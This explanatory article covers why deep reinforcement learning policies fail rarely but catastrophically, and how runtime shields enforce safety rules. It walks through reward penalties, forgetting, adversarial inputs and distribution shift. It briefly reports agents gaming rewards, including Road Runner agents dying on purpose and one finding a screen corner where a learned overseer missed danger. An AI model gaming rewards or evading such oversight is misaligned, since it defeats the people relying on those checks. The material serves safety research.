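# Why deep reinforcement learning policies sometimes fail catastrophically, and how shields guard against it

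## What are a deep reinforcement learning policy, a catastrophic failure and a shield?

In deep reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions. The network acts in an environment, usually a simulator at first, and a training algorithm adjusts it to make actions that lead to high reward more likely. The method has produced programs that beat leading human players at Go and the video game Dota 2, and engineers have applied it to robots, cars and the cooling of data centres. But Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write that deep reinforcement learning "remains vulnerable to occasional catastrophic failures without additional safeguards". They study a safeguard called a shield, a separate component that checks the network's actions against a formal safety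 rule and overrides any action that would break it.

### The loop of observation, action and reward

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a drone that has to deliver a package across a city without hitting anything. Time is divided into discrete steps. At each step, the drone's controller, called the agent, receives an observation, such as the drone's position, and picks an action, such as flying north. The environment, which is everything outside the controller, including the wind, then moves to a new state and returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The designer chooses the reward, and might give +10 for a delivery, with a small deduction for each step and a large one for a crash. This repeats until the episode ends with a delivery, a crash or a time limit.

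The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, a function that gives the probability of each next state, and a function that gives the reward for each transition. In the drone example, the states are cells on a grid. If the drone flies north from cell 4A, it reaches cell 4B with probability *p*, and with probability 1 − *p* the southwest wind carries it diagonally into cell 5B, which contains a building. "Markov" means that only the present state and action affect these probabilities, so how the drone got to 4A doesn't matter. Real agents often see only part of the state. For example, a robot with a laser scanner can measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in each direction but can't detect what is behind that obstacle.

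A policy is a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in the environment and the policy.

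To find a good policy, the agent has to explore, which means trying actions whose consequences it doesn't yet know. It exploits when it takes the best action it has found so far. Deployment is the phase after training, when the policy does its real job and its weights usually no longer change. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee safety during training or deployment. An agent can take harmful actions while exploring, as when an untrained drone flies into a building, and even an agent that only exploits may pick an unsafe action.

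### What the neural network adds, and what it takes away

For a small grid, the policy could be a table with one row per cell, and an engineer could read every row. Such a table is impossible for camera images. A greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels with 256 shades has 256⁷⁰⁵⁶ possible values, so practically every image the agent meets in use is new to it. A neural network replaces the table with a function whose adjustable weights the training algorithm fits to experience. Similar inputs then tend to produce similar actions, so the policy can act sensibly in states it never visited. This ability, called generalisation, is the reason for using a network.

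The drawback is that an engineer can't look up the network's action for each state in a table. In a state it didn't visit during training, the network computes an action from thousands or millions of weights learned from other states. An engineer can run the network on a particular input to see what it does, but can only test inputs they have thought of. The alternative is a mathematical proof that covers a whole region of inputs. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) mention serious efforts to produce such proofs, but judge that these controllers are often too complex for rigorous guarantees.

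### Catastrophic and occasional

A catastrophic failure here means an event so harmful or irreversible that good average performance does not compensate for it. For example, a delivery robot that takes twice as long as it should gets a low score, but faster trips later can make up for the delay. If the robot falls down a stairwell, perhaps onto somebody, no number of fast trips makes up for the fall.

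*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company that judges one crash in which its car is at fault to outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By that judgement, a car that causes crashes more often than once per 100 million miles is worse than no car, however well it drives the rest of the time. The figure depends on how people weigh the harm of a crash against the benefits of driving. Experiments mostly use simulated stand-ins for catastrophic failures. In the same paper, a failure is any collision with a wall in a racing simulator or any fall by a simulated humanoid. Nobody gets hurt, so the measured rates are good evidence of how often trained policies fail but only indirect evidence of harm.

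A policy's failure rate is the probability that an episode contains a failure, averaged over the starting conditions the policy will meet and all other sources of chance. The humanoid of Uesato and colleagues trained for 300,000 episodes on the task of standing up without falling over, and afterwards fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Someone who watched a thousand of those later episodes would have a 99% chance of seeing no fall. But the chance of at least one failure grows with use. If episodes are independent and each fails with probability *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ over *n* episodes. For the humanoid, it is about 9% over 10,000 episodes, 63% over 110,000, and more than 99.9% over a million. A fleet of a thousand robots that each run ten episodes a day would run a million episodes in 100 days.

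Other trained policies fail much more often. The navigation robot of Kim and colleagues still collided in 1.2% of episodes after training. At that rate, it would more likely than not collide at least once in 58 trips. The standard in commercial aviation is far stricter. According to Hobbs and colleagues, manufacturers have to show that safety constraints hold under any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. The failure rate in the humanoid task would be that low only if each episode lasted more than a year.

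Each of these rates also applies only to a particular policy and set of starting conditions. If the humanoid starts from more unusual poses, or the robot works in a more cluttered building, the old rate no longer holds.

### The safety specification

A safety specification is a formal statement of what must never happen, which designers keep separate from the reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank whose controller opens and closes the inlet valve. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in some unknown way, so the controller learns from a reward for low consumption. The safety specification requires that the tank never overflow or run dry, and that the valve keep its setting for at least three seconds after every switch, to limit wear. In the technical sense, a safety property is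 one whose violation always happens at a definite moment and can't be undone by anything that comes later, which is why a monitor can enforce it as events unfold. For example, "the drone never hits a building" is a safety property, but "the drone delivers the package eventually" is not, because a drone that hasn't delivered yet still might. Adding a deadline of 30 minutes makes it a safety property.

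### The shield

A shield is an external component that restricts or replaces the policy's actions at runtime so that the specification holds. In its simplest position it sits between the policy and the environment:

```
                  observation
     +---------------+------------------+
     |               |                  |
     v               v                  |
  policy --------> shield --------> environment
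         proposed          executed
          action            action
```

The sketch omits the reward, which matters only in training. If the proposed action is safe, the shield passes it on unchanged; otherwise it substitutes a safe one. This arrangement is called a post-shield. A pre-shield instead gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses.

The water tank shows why a shield has to look ahead. Between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out at all times, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open. Suppose the tank holds 95 litres, the valve has been closed for a while, and the policy proposes to open it. The level is within its limits, but once opened, the valve has to stay open for three seconds. In the worst case, 6 litres flow in and none flow out, which would exceed the tank's 100-litre capacity by 1 litre. The shield therefore keeps the valve closed.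 At 50 litres, opening the valve carries no such risk, so the shield leaves the choice to the policy, which can take energy use into account.

The calculation needed the limits on the flows and the rule about the valve. These make up the safety model, the part of the environment's dynamics needed to judge whether an action is safe. The safety model leaves out the heater's energy curve and is usually much simpler than a full description of the environment. The shield's guarantee holds only if this model is correct. If the inlet can actually deliver 3 litres per second, more than the model assumes, the shield will allow actions that flood the room.

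The shield uses only the observation and the proposed action, so it does not need access to the network's weights. Engineers can retrain or replace the policy and keep the same shield, as long as the specification and the safety model still hold.

### Where shields came from

The idea behind shields is older than deep learning. In the 1980s Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed a theory of supervisory control for systems that move from event to event, such as factories and communication networks. Their survey *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) divides events into those a supervisor can disable and those it cannot, such as a machine breaking down. The supervisor tracks the sequence of events so far and disables events that could lead to a forbidden sequence. In one example, a cat and a mouse are in a maze of five rooms with one-way doors, and the supervisor can shut all but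 one of the doors. They must never be in the same room, and each must always be able to return to where it started. The solution lets either animal leave its home room first, then shuts the other one in until the first returns. The theory also shows that a broad class of such problems has a single least restrictive solution, which permits everything any other correct supervisor would permit. Permissive shields likewise aim to block no more than safety requires.

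A second line of work came from industrial software. Factories kept outdated control programs because a faulty upgrade could stop production. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) addresses this problem with the Simplex architecture, which runs the new, untrusted program beside a trusted safety controller. The new program communicates with the outside only through the safety controller, which can therefore take over and hold the plant in a safe state. To demonstrate this, Sha and colleagues balanced an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to put bugs into the control software while it ran. The safety controller is an early form of what later work calls a fallback controller. The report also separates safety specifications from performance specifications, and distinguishes "mishap" states, in which damage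 occurs, from "hazardous" states, which lie between normal operation and a mishap.

Aircraft now carry systems of this type. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Then an automatic ground-collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The untrusted controller was a human, but the system needed only the aircraft's path and the terrain below it, so the same logic applies when a neural network is flying.

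The term "shield" comes from work on hardware. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) wanted to protect circuits too complex to verify in full. Earlier enforcement methods could halt a misbehaving program or hold back its actions until they had proved harmless. A circuit that runs a traffic light must output a signal at every time step, so its shield must correct errors immediately, without knowing what comes next. In their example, a highway crosses a farm road. Two of the rules are that both roads never have green together and that both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. A very small shield can enforce these two rules. It lets the highway light turn green only if the controller outputs green for it and no emergency vehicle is approaching. The same conditions apply to the farm-road light, but the controller must also not be outputting green for the highway.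 A third rule, that both lights must turn red before green passes from one road to the other, requires the shield to keep track of the past. An algorithm computes the shield from the rules, whereas people write a Simplex safety controller by hand. *Shield Synthesis* requires correctness, meaning that the circuit and shield together always obey the rules, and minimum interference, meaning that the shield changes the output only when it must and as little as possible.

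Alshiekh and colleagues brought the idea to reinforcement learning two years later. The shielded component was now an agent that changes as it learns, and the specification had to hold during training as well as afterwards. They also added a coarse model of the environment, because the agent acts on a physical world where a mistake may become unavoidable well before it is visible, as with the valve at 95 litres.

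Researchers have since extended the method considerably, but few practitioners use it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the expertise in formal methods and the engineering effort needed to create a shield, especially to build the model. It offers a software tool, Tempest, that computes the shield, and ready-made models for a family of small grid-world test environments. For any other environment, someone still has to supply the model.

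## Why does rewarding good behaviour not prevent rare disasters?

### Two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can reach its destination by two routes. The short route earns a reward of 10 per trip but passes the top of a stairwell, where the robot falls once in 10,000 trips. The long route earns 9 and never leads to a fall. The designer makes each fall cost a penalty *P*, so that a trip with a fall earns −*P* instead of 10. The expected return of the short route is then

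0.9999 × 10 − 0.0001 × *P* = 9.999 − *P*/10,000.

This drops below 9 only if *P* exceeds 9,990. A penalty of 1,000 is a hundred times the reward for a successful trip, but it lowers the average by only 0.1, so the short route remains optimal. Over a million trips on the short route, the robot falls about 100 times but still collects about 9.9 million in reward, against 9 million on the long route.

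Suppose a safe route gives a reward of *b*, while a risky one gives a larger reward *a* if it succeeds but incurs a penalty if it fails, which happens with probability *p*. The safe route has the higher expected reward only if the penalty exceeds (*a* − *b*)/*p* − *a*, so the rarer the failure, the larger the penalty must be. With rewards of *a* = 10 and *b* = 9 and a fall once in a million trips, the penalty would have to exceed 999,990.

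The training has worked correctly here. A penalty of 1,000 makes one fall about as bad as a thousand slow deliveries, and if that were true, the short route would be the right choice. The problem arises when the designer thinks a fall is far worse than that but hasn't worked out the ratio. Some training methods limit the expected harm from failures or give extra weight to the worst outcomes. This changes what the agent maximises, but the agent still has to learn from the same experience.

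### Rewards that misstate the harm

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did this kind of calculation for reward functions from published research on self-driving cars. For nine of these functions, they could compute the return for three outcomes: the car reaches its destination, crashes halfway, or stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

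They then computed how much risk each reward function tolerates. This is the success probability *p* at which driving and staying parked have equal value:

G(parked) = *p* · G(success) + (1 − *p*) · G(crash),

where G is the return of a drive. Knox and colleagues converted *p* into kilometres per collision and compared it with rough figures for human drivers. None of the nine reward functions required the car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would still favour driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. One of the nine came from work on a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply, and the calculation leaves out discounting, which nearly all of the papers used in training. But neither point comes close to explaining a factor of 2,000.

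How researchers choose the reward values probably explains more. All eight research groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained car drove satisfactorily. This process can reveal crashes that happen once in ten test drives, but not ones that happen once in ten thousand.

A reward can also leave out part of the harm. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the simplest way to include safety is to give a hand-set negative reward for a collision and zero otherwise. A car that misses a cyclist by a few centimetres then scores the same as one that leaves plenty of room.

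In the video game Road Runner, the wrong reward led agents to get themselves killed on purpose. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes how trained agents learn that dying at a precise moment sends them back to repeat part of the first level. They earn more points there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. Saunders and colleagues tried to block this with a second network that had learned from a human overseer which actions to stop. After 16 million frames, the agent found a corner of the screen where that network failed to detect the danger, and it waited there for the Coyote.

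### A penalty the robot never receives

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot sets the penalty at 20,000, which is large enough to make the long route optimal. The true average return of the short route is now about 8. But the robot learns only from the rewards it receives, and the chance that it never falls in 5,000 training trips along the short route is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. If it never falls, the average return it observes is exactly 10, the same as if the penalty were zero or 20 million.

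With one fall in the 5,000 trips, the observed average is about 6, and with two it is about 2. So no training run of this length gives an estimate near the true value of 8, and most give one that favours the dangerous route. A larger penalty makes each fall lower the average more, but it doesn't make the robot fall more often during training. Because these failures are so rare, finding them by testing also takes many trials.

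Saunders and colleagues state that model-free agents, which learn without building a model of their environment, won't avoid a catastrophic action unless they have already tried that action or a similar one. A robot that has fallen down other stairwells may therefore generalise to this one. A simulator can also give the robot this experience by starting many episodes at the top of the stairs, provided that it reproduces falls accurately and that somebody thought of the stairs.

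### What very large penalties do

The right penalty is hard to know, and setting a very large one to be safe makes the returns noisy. With a penalty of 20,000, the return of a single trip on the short route has a standard deviation of about 200 around its mean of 8. The robot would need about 160,000 trips on that route to reduce the standard error of its average return to 0.5, which is half the difference between the two routes' mean returns.

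Saunders and colleagues warn that deep reinforcement learning won't always handle rewards that are extreme outliers, though they did not measure this. Some algorithms avoid such outliers by clipping, which replaces every positive reward with +1 and every negative one with −1. Saunders and colleagues used clipping for the game Space Invaders and point out that no penalty can then outweigh the rewards of a whole episode.

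*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) measures the effect of penalty size. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid to a goal without stepping into lava. It earned +1 at the goal and lost 0.1 at every step, and a quarter of the time a random move replaced the one it had chosen. The penalty for lava ranged from 0 to 5. With small penalties the agent learned unsafe policies that ended episodes early, and with large ones it took longer to settle on a policy. The agent stored its values in a table, so a neural network can't have caused the slowdown.

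A penalty can also produce an agent that hardly moves. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to cross an island to a goal, with a penalty for entering the water. The agent explored at first, fell in, and came to assign low values to all actions in all states, even far from the water. It ended up moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode timed out after 100 steps. An otherwise identical agent that also received its distance from the nearest water learned to reach the goal. So the penalty alone did not stop the first agent from crossing; that agent had also failed to learn which cells were risky. The comparison did not vary the penalty's size, so it doesn't show that larger penalties make the problem worse.

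Knox and colleagues consider the same problem in driving. If a policy crashes often early in training, a realistic collision penalty makes staying parked the best option it has found, so it never gets the practice it needs. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its realistic value as the driving improves.

There may be a good penalty weight between too small and too large, but finding it takes work. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) compares weights on five simulated control tasks. Weights of 0.1 or less often led to higher reward and more violations, weights of 1, 10 and 100 usually led to lower reward and fewer violations, and no single weight was good for all five tasks. The search also grows quickly with the number of requirements. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent has to navigate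 while looking at a marker, staying out of lava and keeping its energy up. Trying seven weights for one requirement takes seven training runs, but trying every combination for all three takes 343, at three million steps each. Some tasks are less sensitive to the choice. In a grid world in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), penalties of 1, 5 and 10 all worked well, while 0.001 had almost no effect.

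### Learning to avoid a disaster, then relearning it

Now suppose the penalty is right and the robot has fallen often enough to switch to the long route. If training continues, it may still go back. Its new experience comes from the long route, so falls disappear from the data. The network uses the same weights for all states, and updates that improve its behaviour on the long route can also change what it computes at the top of the stairs. This is an instance of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when a neural network trains on new data. ("Catastrophic" here describes the loss of learning, not an accident.)

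Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) studied this in deep Q-networks (DQNs) in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. A DQN estimates Q(*s*, *a*), the return to expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and acting well from then on, and the agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The network trains on samples from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that discards the oldest entries when it is full. Lipton and colleagues argue that a large penalty works only until the catastrophes leave the buffer. Even if the buffer kept everything, the share of catastrophes in it would shrink towards zero. An agent that keeps its estimates in a table doesn't have this problem, because its entry for the cliff edge stays the same until it visits the edge again.

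The simplest test, Adventure Seeker, puts a player on a hill that rises to the right. The player's position is a number between 0 and 1. Each move shifts it by 0.01 to the left or right, plus some random noise, and the reward at each step equals the position. The episode ends if the player falls off either end. A good policy is to go right below some threshold and left above it. The DQN quickly learned to stay on the hill, but with further training it began always moving right and went over the edge. In Cart-Pole, where the agent has to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart, the DQN also kept failing, and its failure rate settled at a constant level.

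Lipton and colleagues propose a remedy called intrinsic fear, which adds a second network F that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the states just before it go into a separate "danger" buffer, and half of every training batch for F comes from that buffer. F therefore keeps training on dangerous states even when the agent rarely reaches them. A DQN normally adjusts Q(*s*, *a*) towards the target *r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′), where *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action *a*′. Intrinsic fear subtracts λF(*s*′) from this target, which lowers the value of actions that lead towards danger as well as those that cause the catastrophe itself. The designer must set λ and supply a way to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened.

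In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, the agent with fear also did far better than the plain DQN, but F had to predict danger 20 steps ahead, because five steps before a fall is too late to save the pole. The results were mixed in the Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the agent with fear got more reward and lost fewer lives. In Freeway, it learned to cross the road, while the plain DQN got no reward in the time allowed. In Seaquest, it got more reward but died about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suspect that Seaquest gives a strong incentive to trade lives for points. If so, this is another case of the problem of the two routes, which better memory doesn't solve. They also prove that the fear penalty reduces average reward only slightly if an optimal policy rarely enters the danger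 zone, but the theorem doesn't bound the number of catastrophes.

One result from the same paper fits the forgetting explanation badly. A DQN trained on extra samples of catastrophic states, without the fear network, did no better than before. If a shortage of examples were the whole problem, the extra samples should have helped. Part of the problem may be that the reward in Adventure Seeker rises right up to the edge, so the network has to represent a sudden drop just beyond the most rewarding states.

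Saunders and colleagues ran an independent test in the game Pong. They counted it as a catastrophe when the agent's paddle came close to the bottom of the screen, and made the penalty larger than the best return of a whole game. The agent mostly learned to avoid this, but its catastrophe rate levelled off above zero. To find out why, they used a separate program to intercept and penalise an agent's catastrophic actions, and counted how often the agent tried one. They did this with and without further learning, and with and without random sampling of actions from the policy's probabilities.

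| Choice of action | Further learning | Attempts per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled | On | 0.012 |
| Most probable | On | 0.079 |
| Sampled | Off | 0.003 |
| Most probable | Off | 0 |

Always taking the most probable action, which removes random sampling, increased the attempts while learning continued. This suggests that sampling was not to blame. The rate fell only when learning stopped. In the ordinary agent, the probability of a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3 long after the agent had mastered the game. This is good evidence that continued training causes the attempts, though other kinds of instability in training could produce the same pattern.

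It also suggests the simple precaution of freezing the weights before deployment, as engineers usually do. But if the network were frozen when that probability was 0.3, the mistake would be permanent.

Later work gives more direct evidence for the role of missing examples. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on agents that learned four parking manoeuvres one after another. Agents trained with PPO, which learns only from fresh experience, lost their skill at the first manoeuvre soon after they began learning the second. Agents trained with SAC, which learns from past experience stored in a replay buffer, kept their old skills as long as the buffer still held enough old samples.

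The clearest causal evidence comes from language models. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) collected the successful answers that small models had produced during reinforcement learning on puzzles, mathematics and programming. They then trained fresh copies to imitate these answers, either in their original order or shuffled. In all six combinations of model and subject, the same answers caused more forgetting in their original order. In one programming test, success rates ended an average of 12.4 percentage points below their earlier peaks with the original order and 4.3 points below with shuffling. Mixing in older answers reduced forgetting in all six combinations. These models forgot how to solve problems rather than how to avoid accidents, but the mechanism is the one Lipton and colleagues described, in which a changing policy changes its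 own training data.

Results are more mixed for keeping old disasters in the training data. The agent in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of training steps. Restarting some episodes from situations that had ended badly made it more cautious but didn't raise its average reward. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) reports less forgetting when unsafe samples are kept in a separate buffer and drawn on disproportionately often. In a maze experiment in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), separate buffers for good and bad experiences made learning more stable than a shared buffer did. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) store every catastrophic mistake in a database, which their agent uses to avoid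 repeating it.

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, train a network to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot is about to fall. They keep a separate buffer of unsafe samples because falls become rare as the robot improves, and the predictor could otherwise lose what it learned about earlier kinds of failure. Their method also labels the states that lead up to a fall, as intrinsic fear does. This labelling may matter as much as the buffer, and it could explain why Lipton and colleagues gained nothing from replaying the catastrophes alone.

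### Would the right reward be enough?

A defender of reward can reply that all of these are failures of execution. With a correct penalty, enough data and a policy that is exactly optimal, reward alone would suffice. For a broad class of problems this is a theorem. Nangue Tasse and colleagues consider undiscounted tasks in which every episode ends in either a safe or an unsafe state. If the reward for an unsafe ending lies below

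(R_min − R_max) × D/C,

and below R_min, then every optimal policy makes unsafe endings as unlikely as they can be. R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest ordinary rewards, and D is the longest time that any policy that eventually finishes takes on average to do so. C measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of a safe ending. For the two routes, with each trip counted as one step, the rewards are 9 and 10, D is 1 and C is 0.0001. The formula gives −10,000, just beyond the 9,990 calculated above.

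The longer a disaster takes to unfold, the larger the penalty needed to prevent it, because future penalties are discounted. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) shows that a penalty applied at every step after a violation is sufficient if it exceeds (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max, where H is the largest number of steps between an unsafe action and the violation. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, this threshold is about 0.11 if H is 10 and about 151 if H is 500. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) finds similar exponential growth in continuous time. It recommends penalising the first failure when one leads to another.

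Setting the correct penalty is the easiest of the three conditions to meet, because an unsure designer can set it too high and accept slower learning. But C depends on how likely the failures are, which is usually unknown when they are rare. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that C and D are hard to estimate. Their practical method treats C as 1 and increases the penalty as the agent has accidents. In a simulated navigation task, it led to far fewer collisions than three standard algorithms. For the two routes, however, setting C to 1 would shrink the penalty from 10,000 to 1.

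Enough data is out of reach whenever failures are rare and no simulator reproduces them, and the supply dries up as the policy improves.

The theorems cover only optimal policies, and training can fail to find one even in easy cases. In Pong, the penalty was larger than any possible return and the catastrophe was simple and easy to reach, yet the agent kept attempting it about once in 80 episodes. A policy can also be very close to optimal in return without being safe. In the two-route example with a penalty of 20,000, a robot that still takes the short route on a tenth of its trips has an expected return of 8.9, about 1% below the optimum of 9, and falls about ten times in a million trips. In 99% of tests of a thousand trips, it would not fall, and its average return in those tests would be about 9.1, higher than that of the optimal robot, which never falls.

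## Why does a policy that works almost everywhere fail badly in some states?

Training raises the average return, so it gives little weight to states that the agent rarely visits. In those states, the network's output depends mostly on what it learned elsewhere. The output usually works, but sometimes it is badly wrong, and the average return hardly changes because the state is rare.

### Small changes to the input

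A network that plays the video game Pong scores each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. Suppose "up" leads "down" by 0.5 on an image of 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1. For very small changes to the image, the lead behaves almost like a weighted sum of the 7,056 pixel values. Suppose each weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Darkening every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightening the rest by 0.01 reduces the lead by 7,056 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.71. The paddle now moves down, although no pixel has changed by more than 1% of its range. If each pixel changes by 0.01 in a random direction instead, most of the effects cancel and the lead typically changes by only 0.008.

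In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used essentially this calculation to attack policies for four Atari games, trained with three different algorithms. Changes too small for a person to notice sharply reduced the scores. The attack often still worked when they computed the changes on a different network trained for the same game. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses formal verification, which can prove facts about whole regions of inputs, to score networks by their susceptibility to such changes, and describes the harmful changes as abundant.

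In the Pong example, the worst change is 84 times as effective as a typical random one, and 84 is the square root of the number of pixels. With fewer inputs the gap is smaller, so random noise can do more of the damage. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) discusses a test in which a policy controls HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot. The policy receives only 17 numbers, mostly joint angles and speeds. Without noise, its return was 5,751. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 on the observations cut this to 901, with no adversary. Noise with the same standard deviation on the actions cut it only to 3,790, though this doesn't necessarily mean the two disturbances were equally strong.

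### When conditions change after training

Noise on the observations is one kind of distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. Wibowo and colleagues trace such shifts to five sources. They write the probability of one step of interaction as

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′),

where *s* is the state, *o* the observation, *a* the action, *s*′ the next state and *r* the reward. Each factor can change separately. For a delivery robot, p(s) changes when it starts work in a new building, p(o | s) when its lens gets dirty, and p(s′ | s, a) when the floor is wet. The factor p(a | s, o) changes if engineers round the network's numbers to fit a cheaper chip, and p(r | s, a, s′) if they redefine the reward.

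Wibowo and colleagues tested an agent that sees only its immediate surroundings and has to reach a target past ten obstacles in a 30-by-30 grid world. They changed one factor at a time after 250 episodes, and the agent went on learning for another 150. The average success rates for a deep Q-network over all 400 episodes were as follows.

| Source of the shift | What changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
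| None | Nothing | 0.687 |
| Policy implementation | Action scores rounded to fixed steps | 0.639 |
| Dynamics | Obstacles move one cell per step | 0.616 |
| Reward | Smaller penalty for obstacles and prize for the target, larger cost per step | 0.594 |
| Initial state | Start on the right side, not at the bottom | 0.522 |
| Observation | View displaced by one cell in both directions | 0.479 |

The first 250 episodes were the same in every row, so the differences come from the last 150. Shifting the view by one cell therefore lowered the success rate in those episodes by roughly 55 percentage points. Which change did the most harm depended on the algorithm. Moving obstacles hurt PPO more than any other change did, but the deep Q-network recovered from them better than from any other change.

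Those agents could still learn, whereas a policy with frozen weights can't recover. Changes in the reward don't affect a frozen policy's behavior, though, because it doesn't receive the reward as an input. In a driving simulator, agents trained on highways by seven methods then drove, without further training, on roads with roundabouts, narrow sections and tunnels. With six of the methods, agents lost more than 80% of their return, and with the seventh they lost 58%, by Wibowo and colleagues' approximate comparison with training scores. Agents trained by a method called SVEA did slightly better than in training under mild changes of weather and lighting, but lost 96% on the new roads. So robustness to one kind of change is poor evidence of robustness to another.

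Losses this large would show up within a few test drives on the new roads. Rare disasters come from rare changes. If the floor is wet two days a year and the robot skids towards the stairs whenever the floor is wet, the robot will look faultless on the other 363 days.

### A wrong goal that training rewarded

A policy can also remain skilled in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. Suppose every training building has yellow tape on the floor in front of the stairs. A robot that has learned to avoid drops and one that has learned to avoid yellow tape behave identically in these buildings, so they earn the same reward. In a building without tape, the robot that avoids tape still steers around the furniture, but it goes over the edge of the top step because that is the shortest path.

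Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and pits to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When they put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end, still dodging the obstacles. Putting the coin in random places in a few per cent of the training levels made this much less common. The remedy can therefore be a small change to the training levels, but someone first has to notice that the coin is always at the end.

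In another game, agents earned reward by opening chests, and each chest needed a key. The training levels had more chests than keys, so picking up every key always helped agents earn more reward. In levels with more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they didn't need. A larger reward for opening chests would not have corrected this, because collecting keys also let agents open the most chests in the training levels.

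### What the observation leaves out

Sometimes a policy fails because two different states give it nearly the same input. A laser beam mostly passes through clear glass, so a robot's scanner can give nearly identical readings for an open doorway and a closed glass door. The policy must respond the same way to both. If 999 of every 1,000 such readings in training came from open doorways, driving on is right 99.9% of the time, and the policy can't learn the exception from the readings. More training won't help, but a camera or a memory of where the glass doors are might.

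Hidden changes can also be hard to detect. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and sees the correct side through its camera. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera image is mirrored. The agent still sees "left" in 70% of episodes, but in those episodes it is now on the right. Someone who monitored only the first image of each episode would find nothing unusual. The fault could show only once the agent moved and the image moved the wrong way.

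### How one error leads to another

A wrong action does immediate harm in some states, such as the edge of a stairwell. In others, it takes the agent somewhere it has little experience and is more likely to make another mistake.

Suppose a robot's trip has 100 steps and the robot picks a wrong action in one of every 1,000 familiar states. If mistakes don't affect what follows, it makes an average of 0.1 wrong moves per trip. If instead any mistake takes it into unfamiliar states, where every further action is wrong until the trip ends, the average rises to about 4.9. With an error rate of ε and T steps, the average is about εT in the first case and close to εT²/2 in the second, as long as εT is small. Doubling the length of the trip therefore roughly quadruples the number of mistakes in the second case. The chance of making at least one mistake is about 9.5% in both cases, but in the second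 the robot can't recover from it and crashes.

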